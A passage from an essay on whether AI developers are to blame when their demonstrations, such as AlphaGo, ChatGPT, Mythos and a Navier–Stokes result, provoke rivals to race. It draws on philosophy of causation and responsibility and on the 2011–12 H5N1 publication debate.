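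This is good evidence against expecting a large jump after a long ban, but it is less relevant to a company that delays a product. If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, it would still have kept working on GPT-4 through the winter of 2022–23. Investors would have been more surprised in March, and policymakers would have started paying attention later. But three or four months is too short for much to build up, so waiting until March would probably have done little to slow AI or to make its later progress more abrupt.

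Another commenter on Christiano's post made the simpler objection that people could still decide together not to rush when a delay ended, contrary to what the overhang argument assumes.

### "It would have happened anyway"

Politicians defend arms sales much as developers defend demonstrations. When Hong Kong's police used British tear gas on protesters in 2014, Britain's foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, said they "could buy CS gas from the US". Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, calls this the inconsequence argument, which holds that the sale is permissible because the victims would have been no better off without it.

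A shorter shift in the date does less harm. If a technology does the same damage every month, a developer that brings it forward by one month adds one month's damage. Ord derives a similar result for humanity's whole future. Let v₀ be the value of a year of life on Earth now, v₁ the value of a year at the very end, and δ the shift in years. If all progress comes earlier but the end date stays the same, the total value changes by about (v₁ − v₀)δ. If the end comes earlier too, for example because the technology itself causes it, humanity loses about v₀δ. Either way, the change in value is proportional to the shift. But Ord's simple model moves everything forward together, and a developer may bring forward a dangerous ability without the means to control it. The harm from losing a week also varies. Christiano thought a week mattered little in 2018 because so few people were then working to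 reduce the risks.

The measure can mislead when an event is overdetermined, meaning that several causes are present and each would have been enough by itself. Suppose AlphaGo and the American report would each have persuaded China to add its AI megaproject in February 2017. If only one of them had been missing, the decision would have come on the same day, so each has a date shift of zero. If both had been missing, it might have come a year later. The zeros don't mean that neither event influenced the decision, because a date shift measures only what one event changed while everything else stayed in place. It cannot divide responsibility among several causes.

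Even if an act did not make rivals move any sooner, it may still have been wrong. In an example by the philosopher Bernard Williams, a soldier is about to kill twenty villagers but will spare nineteen if a traveller, Jim, kills one. Many people think Jim may do it, partly because that villager would die anyway. Christensen discusses a variation by Victor Tadros in which the soldier means to kill only one villager and offers Jim some jellybeans to do it instead. The villager is no worse off, but Tadros thinks it is "surely wrong" for Jim to kill. Christiano's view of ChatGPT is compatible with a similar judgement. He rejected the $10 billion estimate, but thought it reasonable to call the release "a really destructive decision by OpenAI".

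The developer's knowledge at the time also matters. Christensen imagines an arms seller whose evidence suggests that nobody else is offering the weapons, and who learns only afterwards that somebody was. The sale made no difference, but the seller could not justifiably have assumed that beforehand. Similarly, a developer that expects a date shift of 11.4 months cannot excuse itself because a competitor happens to make a similar demonstration a week later. OpenAI had some reason in November 2022 to think that somebody else would soon release a chatbot, but the rumours were about a system that Anthropic had so far chosen not to release.

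### A defence that everyone can use

*Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover 2003), the Polish translation of a 1975 paper, begins with a scientist who works on chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that the country would do better not to develop them, but says, correctly, that somebody else would otherwise do the work. Every qualified colleague could say the same, and the weapons would still get built.

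Several companies can together bring a demonstration forward by years, even if most of them individually make little difference to the date. Suppose five companies will be ready to make the same demonstration, a month apart, and a sixth will be ready two years after the first. If only the first holds back, the second goes ahead a month later, so the first company's decision changes the date by only a month. The same is true of the second, third and fourth companies if those ahead of them have held back. But if all five held back, the demonstration would come 24 months later.

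If the other four companies have held back, the fifth company's choice moves the date by 20 months, and it can no longer say that somebody else was about to do it. That defence weakens as more competitors hold back, so a developer that relies on it ought to find out what those competitors intend to do.

Developers can also make the defence true by acting on it. Glover's paper describes "spirals", in which an act that seems to make no difference influences what other people do. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021*, a set of course notes on the paper, adds the objection that not doing one's part can be unfair, and therefore wrong, even if the outcome stays the same. A company that releases early because it expects others to do so gives them a reason to hurry and gains an advantage over any that were prepared to wait.

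Developers are not always consistent about whether timing matters. When a critic said that Christiano's work must have had no net effect if others would have done it anyway, Christiano replied, "Doing things sooner matters a lot." He was right, but a developer that takes credit for bringing safety research forward by a few months has to accept that bringing a race forward by as much also matters.

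## Is showing that something can be done a way of helping a rival do it?

Even if a demonstration led a rival to build a dangerous system sooner, the rival still chose to build it and did all the work. How much responsibility the demonstrator shares depends partly on what kind of contribution a demonstration is, since there are more direct ways to contribute to a rival's system.

### From building to rumour

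| Contribution | What the rival receives | What the rival still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Building the system for it | A system made to order | Use it |
| Handing over a finished model | A system made for somebody else | Adapt it and use it |
| Selling it chips | Computing power | Find the method, hire engineers and train a model |
| Publishing the method | Designs or training recipes | Get chips and engineers, and train a model |
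| Showing the result | Knowledge that it works, and perhaps that people want it | All of the above, including finding the method |
| Letting a rumour spread | A hint that it works | Decide whether to believe it, then all of the above |

A company that builds a system for a rival works towards the rival's goals, and if the system causes a disaster, both of them built it. A company that hands over a model made for its own customers hasn't taken part in the rival's plans in this way. The moral difference is fairly small, though, because either way the rival gets a working system that it might never have built itself.

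A company that sells chips to a rival leaves the rival to do the research. Chips also have many harmless uses, and the seller can stop supplying them. Nobody can take a published method back from the people who have read it. But its author, unlike a chip seller, doesn't choose who gets it and may have no idea what they will do with it. Holtcamp (2012), in *One Study, Two Paths*, describes a 1943 thesis by Arthur Galston, a botany student, on chemicals that hasten flowering. Military researchers used his findings to develop Agent Orange, the defoliant that American forces later used in Vietnam.

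The biggest moral difference is between publishing the method and showing the result. A rival can use chips and methods to build something, but a result gives it only a reason to build. If the result gets out as a rumour, the developer may not have acted deliberately at all, and perhaps just failed to stop an employee from talking.

A less direct contribution can have a larger effect. Rumours about Anthropic's unreleased chatbot may have brought ChatGPT's release forward by three to four months, while selling chips to a company that already has plenty might change nothing. The ranking by directness is therefore a guide to responsibility only when the contributions have similar effects.

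### Reasons and opportunities

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré held that when people trace a harm back to whoever caused it, they usually stop at a free, deliberate and informed act. If one person leaves a gun on a table and another uses it to commit murder, the murderer caused the death. But the first person may still be responsible for giving the murderer a reason or an opportunity to act.

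People give others reasons to act by persuading, bribing or threatening them. For Hart and Honoré, this kind of responsibility normally requires that the second person understood what the first said or did, acted at least partly because of it, and formed the intention to act only afterwards. The first person must also have wanted the second to act, unless he was only giving advice.

Someone who provides an opportunity is responsible mainly if they had a duty to guard against its misuse. In a 1948 English case, a decorator went out and left a customer's house empty and unlocked, and a thief walked in. The court held the decorator liable for what the thief took.

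A demonstration doesn't fit either description well. Google understood what ChatGPT was and hurried because of it, but it had been building chatbots for years, and there is no sign that OpenAI wanted it to hurry. Satya Nadella's hope of making Google dance comes closer. ChatGPT didn't create an opportunity either, since Google could have released a chatbot earlier. OpenAI was more like someone who mentions within a thief's hearing that there is jewellery in the house than like the decorator, although Google, unlike a thief, had every right to do what it did.

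Hart and Honoré's principles are open to dispute. Wright (2024), in *The Nightmare and the Noble Dream*, calls them "allegedly causal", and he is a leading defender of the view that courts really decide such questions on policy grounds. If he is right, a rival's free choice may be a good reason to hold the rival mainly responsible, but it cannot show that the demonstration wasn't a cause. This seems the better way to describe Google in December 2022, because ChatGPT clearly affected what Google did, whoever deserves the blame for Google's lower standards.

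The American philosopher Joel Feinberg also rejected the idea that a voluntary act always breaks the causal chain. In *Causing Voluntary Actions* (1966), he argued that the more expectable the act is, the less it breaks the chain. A search company will very probably respond when millions of people start taking their questions to a competitor's product. But the demonstrator cannot be responsible for the response just because it was expectable. Jewellers expect some thieves to notice their window displays, and few people would blame them for a robbery for that reason.

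### Is doubt a barrier?

Philosophers have usually distinguished only between doing harm and allowing it. In *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, Barry, Lindauer and Øverland add a third category, enabling harm. Suppose a cart rolls down a hill and injures Tom. John did harm if he pushed the cart, allowed harm if he could have stopped it with a rock but didn't, and enabled harm if he took away a rock that would have stopped it. According to a theory two of them had developed earlier, pushing the cart and removing the rock are both actions that contribute to the injury, but only the push starts an unbroken causal process that ends in it.

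Barry and colleagues tested whether other people see the difference. In one experiment, 240 people each read one version of the story and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that John should compensate Tom. In half the versions, John knew what would happen and could easily have prevented it, while in the others he could not have known.

| What John did | He knew | He could not have known |
|---|---|---|
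| Pushed the cart | 6.17 | 4.87 |
| Removed a rock | 5.87 | 2.50 |
| Did not put a rock in the way | 4.27 | 2.63 |

The participants treated John much like someone who does harm if he knew what removing the rock would do, and much like someone who merely allows harm if he didn't. This suggests that people judge an enabler largely by what the enabler knew. But surveys can't settle what John owes Tom, and a rival, unlike a cart, chooses whether to act on what it has been shown.

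A demonstration can also remove the barrier of a rival's doubt. Barry and colleagues describe the psychologist Wolff's theory that people say "enable" when something already tending towards an outcome gets help, and "cause" when something with no such tendency is pushed there. By this standard, ChatGPT enabled Google's release of Bard more than it caused it, because Google already had LaMDA and was holding it back. A demonstration that persuaded a government with no interest in AI to start a programme would be closer to a cause. But that government would also have made a larger decision of its own, which the comparison with a cart leaves out.

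It may also matter who the barrier belongs to. Woollard (2019), in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, imagines a boulder rolling towards Victor, whose car is in its path and would stop it. Woollard thinks that if Bob drives Victor's car away, he harms Victor, because he removes something of Victor's that was protecting him. If the car were Bob's own, she thinks he would not be required to sacrifice as much to avoid driving it away. In her view, enabling harm is a way of allowing it.

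A demonstration removes a rival's ignorance, a barrier the public doesn't own. If the knowledge belongs to anyone, it belongs to the developer, so a demonstration is more like Bob moving his own car. If the developer had promised to keep the result secret and others were relying on that promise, its position would be more like the decorator's.

Supplying a rival with the means to do harm is worse than showing it that something can be done. Barry (2019), in *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*, gives the example of a country that sells arms to a regime that terrorises its own people, and calls knowingly providing such means "a particularly problematic way of contributing to harm". But he also has a more general test, which asks whether the victim would have been fine if the contributor had not been around. Someone hurt by a system that the rival would never have built without the demonstration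 could truthfully say they would have been fine without the demonstrator. The demonstrator is therefore more than a bystander, even though it supplied no tools.

A demonstration can also make a rival more likely to succeed, not just more likely to try. Suppose a rival has ten approaches to test at $10 million each, and exactly one of them works. If it doubts that any of them will, it may give up after three failures, which gives it a 30% chance of finding the right one. If it knows that one works and the prize is large enough, it will keep going until it succeeds, at an average cost of $55 million. The demonstration has raised the rival's chance of success from 30% to 100% without revealing which approach works.

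### The bird-flu papers

In 2011 and 2012, American officials had to decide whether it was safe to publish a dangerous result without the method. It concerned H5N1, a bird flu that had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but did not spread easily between humans. Virologists disagreed about whether it ever could. On 12 September 2011, Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made the virus spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as a stand-in for humans. According to *Science versus Spin* (2012), his team had engineered three mutations and then passed the virus from ferret to ferret ten times. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison reached a similar result by a different method.

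The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity for advice on the two unpublished papers. In December 2011, Holtcamp reports, all 23 members voted to recommend leaving out key details and giving them only to researchers who needed them. Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* reported that the board was content to let the journals publish the general conclusions. The board's members wrote in *Adaptations of Avian Flu Virus Are a Cause for Concern* (2012) that scientists had a primary responsibility "to do no harm", but that the public would benefit from a warning.

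The board thus treated the knowledge that it could be done as the safe and useful part. Swazo (2013), in *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, cites the flu researcher Adolfo García-Sastre, who said the experiments had ruled out the widely held idea that such viruses might be structurally unfit to spread between mammals. Health officials who had believed this now had a reason to prepare. In *The fight over flu* (2012), a set of comments by ten experts, Kwok-Yung Yuen of the University of Hong Kong supported leaving out the details. He did not expect this to stop a determined attacker, but thought it would buy time to stockpile drugs and vaccines.

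But the same news might encourage an attacker. According to *Science versus Spin*, critics feared that the papers would leave malicious readers "inspired and guided", and leaving out the methods would remove only the guidance. Doherty and Thomas (2012) pointed out in *Dangerous for ferrets* that after Fouchier's talk in Malta, somebody with access to the virus could buy a few dozen ferrets and repeat the experiment in a deserted warehouse. Virologists had known for half a century how to adapt flu viruses in this way. If Doherty and Thomas were right, much of what an attacker had lacked was confidence that the experiment would work. They still opposed restrictions on sharing information, and they thought flu would make a poor weapon because it would also infect the attacker's own people.

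The news could be dangerous even if every reader meant well. Sceptics quoted in Nature's *Freeze on mutant flu research set to thaw* expected expanded research to lead dozens more laboratories to create similar viruses, some without adequate safety standards. In *The fight over flu*, Lynn Klotz and Ed Sylvester estimated that each laboratory working on such pathogens had a 1% chance per year of letting one escape. At that rate, the chance of at least one escape in a year is 34% with 42 laboratories and would be 57% with 84. Their 1% rests on only three known escapes, and most escapes would not start a pandemic. Still, the calculation shows how a result can increase danger by attracting even careful people to a field, as a demonstration might attract careful AI companies.

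Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) warn in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that arguing in public about whether to publish a result can draw attention to it and show attackers which approaches experts fear most. An AI company that makes a show of withholding a model runs the same risk.

### Why the advisers changed their minds

The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised versions of the papers. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's in full, and by 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's data and methods after some corrections. The board's *Findings and Recommendations* (NSABB, 2012) explains that most members no longer thought the data were "immediately enabling", because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. The majority also thought that knowing the mutations could help officials watch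 for dangerous strains. The minority believed that Fouchier's paper would enable misuse in the near term, and doubted that monitoring systems could make much use of the data soon.

The board also had a practical reason. One member, Ken Berns, told Holtcamp that the board could not make redaction work because nobody had a good way to send the missing details to the right people abroad, and no agency was willing to take on the job.

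Both times, the board asked mainly whether the details would help someone make a dangerous virus, so its reversal doesn't mean it had decided that feasibility was the real danger. In March it still wanted Fouchier to leave out anything that would enable others to build a virus both lethal and airborne. It could not have kept the basic result secret, since Fouchier had announced it before the board reviewed his paper. Ehrlich (2014), in *H5N1*, argues that officials should have considered the risks when they reviewed the design of the research, long before there were results to publish.

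Publishing a result without its method also prevents outsiders from checking it. In Malta, Fouchier said his virus spread as efficiently as seasonal flu. By the end of February 2012 he was saying that it did not, and that none of the seven ferrets infected through the air had died or was close to death. Lewis and colleagues describe a similar problem from 2013, when researchers announced a new botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins supposedly could not neutralise, but withheld its genetic sequence for safety. When other laboratories obtained samples of the bacterium, their findings contradicted the claim. A developer that announces a frightening ability without enough detail for others to test it could likewise alarm rivals needlessly.

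The case shows that revealing that something can be done can be harmful. Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle, in which the most hazardous information is the piece that is hardest to find, especially when few others are missing. By publishing the conclusion and hiding the method, the board hoped mainly to stop people who could not work out the method themselves. The same policy would do much less to hold back Google or DeepSeek, which already had most of the other pieces.

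### Does a rule against catastrophic risk cover provocation?

Some people believe that nobody may impose a serious risk of catastrophe on others, however great the benefits. Read narrowly, this rule forbids a developer only to build or operate a system that poses such a risk. A duty of care then covers provoking a rival to build one. That duty requires reasonable precautions but lets the developer weigh the risk against the benefits. The narrow rule is stricter than this duty, in the sense Barry uses for responsibilities in general, because a developer cannot excuse breaking it by pointing to the burden of complying or to the good it hopes to do.

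The best argument for a wider rule is that the people at risk have no reason to care whose system kills them. Suppose the rule forbids a developer from building a system with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Demonstrating something safer would raise the chance that a careless rival builds a dangerous system from 20% to 60%, and that system would have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The demonstration then adds 0.4 × 5% = 2 percentage points of risk, twice as much as the forbidden system. It seems odd to prohibit the smaller risk absolutely and let the developer weigh the larger one against its profits. A company could also evade a purely narrow rule by giving its model to a reckless partner.

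The biosecurity board, NSABB, accepted something like the wider rule. It said it favoured open publication unless others could directly misuse the information to create a serious danger soon, or the risks of misuse were so great that no benefit could justify them. The second exception does not require the information to be directly usable, so in principle it could cover information showing that something can be done.

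The best objection to a strict wider rule is that it would give reckless companies power over careful ones. If a company announced that it would answer any new medical AI with a hasty programme, the rule might forbid everyone else to release one. Developers would also find it hard to know whether they were complying. They can test their own systems, however imperfectly, but they can only guess whether a demonstration would raise a rival's chance of building one from 20% to 60% or from 58% to 60%.

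A strict wider rule could even forbid attempts to reduce danger. Lewis and colleagues report that the Geneva Protocol's ban on biological warfare inspired Japan to start its own programme, because Japan inferred that Western powers thought such weapons were useful. Japanese scientists went on to infect prisoners and civilians with plague. The negotiators had given Japan a reason to develop the weapons, but it would be perverse to say that they had broken a rule against imposing catastrophic risk. Defenders of the wider rule could answer that it should count the danger a ban prevents as well as the danger the ban creates. But a company could then justify building a dangerous system by arguing that a rival's would have been worse, and a strict rule is supposed to exclude that kind of excuse.

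This reply is convincing for demonstrations but not for everything else on the scale. A company that hands its model to a rival it knows to be reckless chooses both the recipient and what to give, and it can refuse. The strict rule can therefore cover knowingly supplying the means for a catastrophe as well as building them, which would stop a company from avoiding the rule by working through a partner. Giving a rival a reason would remain under the duty of care.

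That duty could still be demanding. As Woollard explains, Barry and Øverland expect people to give up the most to avoid doing harm, less to avoid enabling it, and less again to avoid allowing it. A demonstrator usually falls towards the lower end of this scale. But if a demonstration would add two percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe, even a weak duty could justify months of delay. And if a developer knows that a reckless rival lacks only proof that the approach works, showing the result comes close to giving the rival the last thing it needs. The developer should be about as reluctant to show the result as to publish the method.

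## What makes a demonstrator more or less to blame?

Two developers who provoke a rival equally can deserve very different amounts of blame, depending on whether they could foresee the response, whether they wanted it, whether a quieter method would have worked as well, what the public gained, and how the rival behaved. None of the AI demonstrations from AlphaGo to Mythos has led to a known disaster, so any blame is mostly for adding to the risk of one.

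### Could the developer see it coming?

People usually blame someone less for a consequence that nobody could have expected. Before AlphaGo's match in Seoul, Eric Schmidt, the executive chairman of Google's parent company, said that "the winner here, no matter who wins, is humanity," according to American Go E-Journal's *Humanity the winner at Deep Mind Challenge Match, Google Chief Says* (2016). After the third game, Le Roux's *Rise of the Machines* (2016) reported that some experts saw AlphaGo's success as a reason to keep AI under human control, but they were worried about the machines themselves, not about a race between countries.

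DeepMind seems to have been just as relaxed a year later. *Exploring the mysteries of Go with AlphaGo and China's top players* (Hassabis and Fan, 2017) announced the Wuzhen event as a collaboration with the Chinese government, including a forum on the future of AI with leading Chinese experts. DeepMind would probably not have asked the government to help host the match if it had feared setting off a Chinese AI programme.

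Others soon connected AlphaGo with China's AI ambitions. Nine days after Ke Jie's last game, *AlphaGo and Beyond* (Kania, 2017) discussed AlphaGo and the Chinese military's plans for AI in warfare. That autumn, Schmidt said the audience had interested him most at Wuzhen, because "all the top computer science people in China had shown up" (Tucker, 2017, *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt*). Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's founders, later traced China's drive in AI to Ke's defeat, according to ZNetwork's review of his book, *AI, Techno-Determinism and Techno-Pessimism*. But only the Seoul match came early enough to have prompted the national plan, and all of these remarks came more than a year after that match. DeepMind might have wondered how China would take a defeat at a game invented there, but expecting it to predict a State Council plan would be asking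 too much.

OpenAI didn't expect ChatGPT to be a success. Sam Altman introduced it as "an early demo of what's possible" in a thread reprinted by Willison (2025). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later told Forbes that "none of us were that enamored by it". Internally, the company called it a "low-key research preview". According to the account Willison quotes, the launch was so quiet that many employees missed it, including some who worked on safety.

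This excuses OpenAI for not foreseeing how popular ChatGPT would be. It is a weaker excuse for overlooking the danger of a race, which OpenAI had been writing about since its 2018 charter. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company said it had spent six months on safety work before launching GPT-4, partly because it worried that racing would lower safety standards. It had been preparing that launch since August 2022, and it hurried out ChatGPT while still holding GPT-4 back. OpenAI knew that a race could do harm, but apparently did not consider whether ChatGPT, which it thought a minor product, might start one.

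Others in the field also worried about haste. A few weeks before ChatGPT's release, Demis Hassabis said he "would advocate not moving fast and breaking things" and compared some AI developers to experimenters who don't realise they are holding something dangerous (Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*).

By 2026 no large developer could plausibly say it had never considered that a demonstration might provoke rivals. When Anthropic announced Mythos, the industry knew the stories of AlphaGo, ChatGPT and DeepSeek's R1, and Anthropic had written about the danger of demonstrations three years earlier. Rivals knew the stories too, and a government that has heard about other countries' Sputnik moments may be readier to declare one of its own, even if the stories are exaggerated. A developer that believes exaggerated stories will expect too much from any announcement,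 and AlphaGo probably brought China's plan forward by less than a year. Still, Anthropic should have expected some pursuit, and it probably did, since it predicted that such abilities would soon spread.

### Did the developer want a response?

A developer that wants a rival to hurry is more to blame than one that merely expects it to. One test is whether the developer would have been disappointed if the rival had done nothing. Microsoft would have been disappointed in February 2023, since Satya Nadella openly hoped to make Google "dance" in response. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT partly because it feared a competitor would launch first, so it would presumably have been pleased if Google had done nothing. DeepMind's victory over Lee Sedol didn't depend on how Beijing responded.

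A developer can also welcome a response it did not seek. Hassabis said in February 2025 that Google had published almost all its innovations, including transformers and AlphaGo, and that "clearly that makes progress go faster" (Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025)). He was defending open science, so he evidently counted the faster progress as a benefit, though he also asked how anyone could stop bad actors from misusing the results. But he was talking about published research, so it would be unfair to conclude that DeepMind hoped the match in Seoul would spur China on.

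Purpose perhaps should not matter so much. Someone harmed by a hastily built system has no reason to care what the company that provoked its builder hoped to achieve. Companies can also describe their purposes however they like. OpenAI explained its Navier–Stokes announcement by saying it was "important to inform the world about the pace of AI progress". The announcement also mentioned an unreleased model "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra, as an advertisement would have.

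A company's actions are better evidence of its purpose than its statements. A developer that only wanted to warn people could leave out whatever mainly helps its sales or reputation. Neither OpenAI in September 2026 nor Anthropic in April did so, and both probably had mixed motives. Purpose clearly affects blame only when the evidence for it is as strong as it is in Microsoft's case.

### Was there a quieter way?

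A developer has less excuse for provoking rivals if it could have got the same benefit with less provocation. DeepMind could have given Go players much of what they gained from AlphaGo without a televised defeat, by publishing games the program had played against itself. After Wuzhen, it began publishing 50 such games, ten a day (Google DeepMind, 2017). Shi Yue, a world champion, said they were "like nothing I've ever seen before". But the games alone would not have shown that AlphaGo could beat Lee Sedol, which was the purpose of the match.

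Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI asked forecasters with good records in prediction contests how different choices about timing, publicity and sales would affect the risk of a race. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce it, and so would a quieter campaign than GPT-3 had had. But the *GPT-4 Technical Report* added that recent launches had shown the limits of quiet publicity, "in particular when novel accessible capabilities are concerned". This almost certainly referred to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had tried to launch quietly a few months earlier. The modest announcement made little difference once millions of people were showing the product to their friends.

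OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without the extra six-month delay that forecasters had predicted would help. It published no figures for how much difference the delay would have made, and it called its forecasting method experimental, so the forecasts don't prove that the release was wrong. But they make the release harder to excuse than ChatGPT's, because this time OpenAI had asked forecasters about the danger beforehand.

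Developers can also provoke rivals by staying silent, as when rumours about Claude hurried the release of ChatGPT. The rumour about the Navier–Stokes problem spread while Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge were still keeping their work private. According to eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week*, one version, a prediction that Claude had solved the problem, got 3.4 million views over a weekend and was wrong in every specific.

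Buckmaster says that on 3 September 2026 he wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI that people seemed confused about which problem the pair had solved. The mathematician asked for details so that the two sides could avoid competing. Buckmaster suggested talking the following week, but OpenAI's agents found their proof on 5 September. If he had explained at once that the pair had solved only the Euler equations, OpenAI might have lost interest in racing them, but it might equally have learned which approach was working. A precise announcement can calm a rival that has heard an exaggerated rumour, but it usually reveals something about the method.

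Anthropic could have made its warning about Mythos a little quieter by leaving out the test scores.

### What did the public gain?

OpenAI's main defence of early release is that it gives people time to adapt. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published about three months after ChatGPT, OpenAI argued that it should release a series of increasingly powerful systems because "a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that is generally as capable as people. By trying each system, people can find out what goes wrong and write rules while the stakes are still "relatively low" (OpenAI, quoted in Department of Energy, 2023), so they will have had some practice when a much more powerful system arrives.

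The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* describes a later version of the argument, in which OpenAI no longer expects a single moment when AI becomes superhuman and wants to learn how to make AI safe from experience with current products. According to the article, this also suits OpenAI's commercial strategy. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but OpenAI would have had a reason to release its products even if the argument were wrong.

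A more serious weakness in the argument is that early release gives people more time only if it brings their preparations forward by more than it brings forward the dangerous system. ChatGPT alerted the public about 15 weeks before GPT-4 would have. If Paul Christiano was right that it also brought powerful AI one to four weeks closer, people gained 11 to 14 weeks to prepare. If his critic's estimate of 8 to 16 weeks was right, they gained at most seven weeks and may have lost one.

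These figures assume that people put the extra time to good use. They also leave out the researchers who were already working on AI safety in 2022. Those researchers did not need ChatGPT to alert them, so its only effect on them was that they lost between one and 16 weeks. The public probably did gain from ChatGPT, but less than OpenAI's argument implies.

AlphaGo gave people an early, harmless sign of how fast AI was improving. *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026), a tenth-anniversary essay, also credits it with showing that AI techniques were ready for real scientific problems. DeepMind's published method would have helped scientists without the match, but the match probably persuaded more of them to look at it. Mythos brought the most direct benefit, because software companies could repair the flaws it found.

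The Navier–Stokes rumour was false, so nobody gained from hearing it. The proof that followed pleased some mathematicians, including Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem and said he was "thrilled", according to Quanta Magazine. But the mathematician Terence Tao had warned that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of new ideas, according to eChai Ventures. The public had little use for getting the proof a few weeks or months sooner.

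### Was the rival reckless or just catching up?

When a competitor builds a similar product with reasonable care, the demonstrator is usually not to blame, because customers get a choice and no single company controls the technology. OpenAI has argued for a future in which "many people, companies, communities, and countries can build, benefit, and hold power" (*Built for broad benefit*). A company that believes this should not consider it a harm when a rival catches up. Anthropic, by contrast, wrote that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead. People who disagree about whether China should have powerful AI will therefore disagree about whether AlphaGo did any damage, even if they agree on what it changed.

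A developer often knows its rivals, and if it has good reason to think that one of them will cut corners, it should take that into account. This is part of the reason it can be fair to blame the demonstrator more when the rival turns out to be reckless, even though the verdict then depends on somebody else's character.

It also matters whether the rival had a reasonable alternative. If a passenger breaks a leg jumping from a car because the driver is speeding wildly, most people will hold the driver responsible. After ChatGPT, Google could hardly have kept its chatbots to itself, so OpenAI shares much of the responsibility for Google releasing one early. But Google was mostly responsible for settling for 80 or 85% on fairness and for releasing Bard against the advice of its own reviewers, because nothing compelled it to do either.

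China's plan was largely ordinary industrial policy, like those of other governments. The Chinese military's interest in AI is more troubling, but it was also a response to American military plans. OpenAI was entitled to attempt a famous open problem after hearing that someone had solved it. Buckmaster's complaints about how the company treated the pair afterwards are a separate matter.

### Does the rival's choice take the blame away?

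Even if Google is more to blame for Bard, that doesn't mean OpenAI is less to blame. Some philosophers call the assumption that it does the "pie fallacy", because it treats responsibility as a pie in which a bigger slice for one person leaves less for everyone else. If two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him, each is as responsible as if nobody else had fired.

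A person's responsibility can still be smaller for other reasons. Suppose a bomber lights a fuse that goes out, and an enemy of the victim happens to walk past and relights it. The bomber seems less responsible for the death than if the fuse had kept burning. But the same would be true if lightning had relit the fuse, and lightning can't be blamed. So the bomber is less responsible because the first lighting was not enough to cause the explosion, not because someone else is to blame.

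A demonstration alone doesn't produce a rival's system. The rival also needs money and engineers, and has to decide to go ahead, so the demonstrator is usually only partly responsible. But the demonstrator isn't less responsible just because the rival deserves a lot of blame.

Many people will think this is still too hard on demonstrators, because adults and states are responsible for their own decisions. The State Council gave its own reasons for its AI plan, and it is rather condescending to treat the Chinese government as merely reacting to a board game. Blaming demonstrators would also give reckless companies the excuse that they were provoked.

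Much of this is right, and it is a good reason to look first to the rival when something goes wrong and not to hold a demonstrator responsible for everything a rival does. But the worry about excuses depends on the pie fallacy, which treats blame as a fixed sum to be divided. Even if OpenAI is partly responsible for Google's haste, Google is still fully answerable for releasing Bard. Compensation is different, because a victim's losses do add up to a fixed sum, which a court may have to divide.

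Being responsible for something is different from being to blame for it. DeepMind may be partly responsible for China adopting its AI plan sooner, but that alone does not mean DeepMind did anything wrong.

### Four cases compared

| | AlphaGo in Seoul, 2016 | ChatGPT, 2022 | Mythos, 2026 | Navier–Stokes rumour, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could the demonstrator foresee the response? | Hardly | A race, but not its scale | Yes | A leak, perhaps, but not a proof within days |
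| Did it want one? | No sign of it | No sign of it | Probably not from rivals | No |
| Was there a quieter way? | A private match, with less effect | A limited test, with less feedback | Fewer test scores | The pair were already keeping quiet |
| What did the public gain? | An early sign of AI's progress | Some time to prepare | Safer software | Nothing from the rumour |
| How did rivals respond? | Mostly ordinary industrial policy | With a chatbot that reviewers had advised against | With wider access for defenders and claims of equal models | By attempting an open problem |
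| Blame for provoking them | Very little | Some | Little | Almost none |

Anthropic knew more about how rivals were likely to respond than OpenAI did in 2022, which makes it more to blame. I think the larger benefit of its warning outweighs that, but someone who doubts that the warning was necessary, or thinks it was mainly advertising, could reasonably blame Anthropic more.

Buckmaster and Alpöge never chose to demonstrate anything, so at most they were careless. According to Buckmaster, Alpöge had received tips that someone had told OpenAI about their progress. If so, that person is more to blame than either of them, although gossip among researchers is hardly a serious wrong. OpenAI made the only deliberate demonstration in this episode. Every competitor could learn from its announcement that a large group of AI agents could solve a Millennium problem within days.

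### What does a demonstrator owe afterwards?

Blame depends on what a developer knew when it acted. Once a rival has responded, the developer knows more, and it may have new duties even if it did nothing wrong. A driver who skids on ice and blocks the road should warn the cars behind, whether or not the driver was at fault.

A developer can't withdraw what it has shown, but it can control its next release. OpenAI was in this position at the end of 2022, when newspapers reported Google's code red and GPT-4 was less than three months from release. Waiting longer to release GPT-4, as the forecasters advised, would have been a natural way to slow the race that ChatGPT had started. OpenAI could reply that Google and Anthropic would have carried on without it, which is a good reason not to wait for years but a weaker reason not to wait a few months.

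OpenAI's charter makes a much more demanding promise. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. The charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. But OpenAI would decide whether a competitor was careful enough to qualify, and a company in a race has a strong incentive to reject its rivals.

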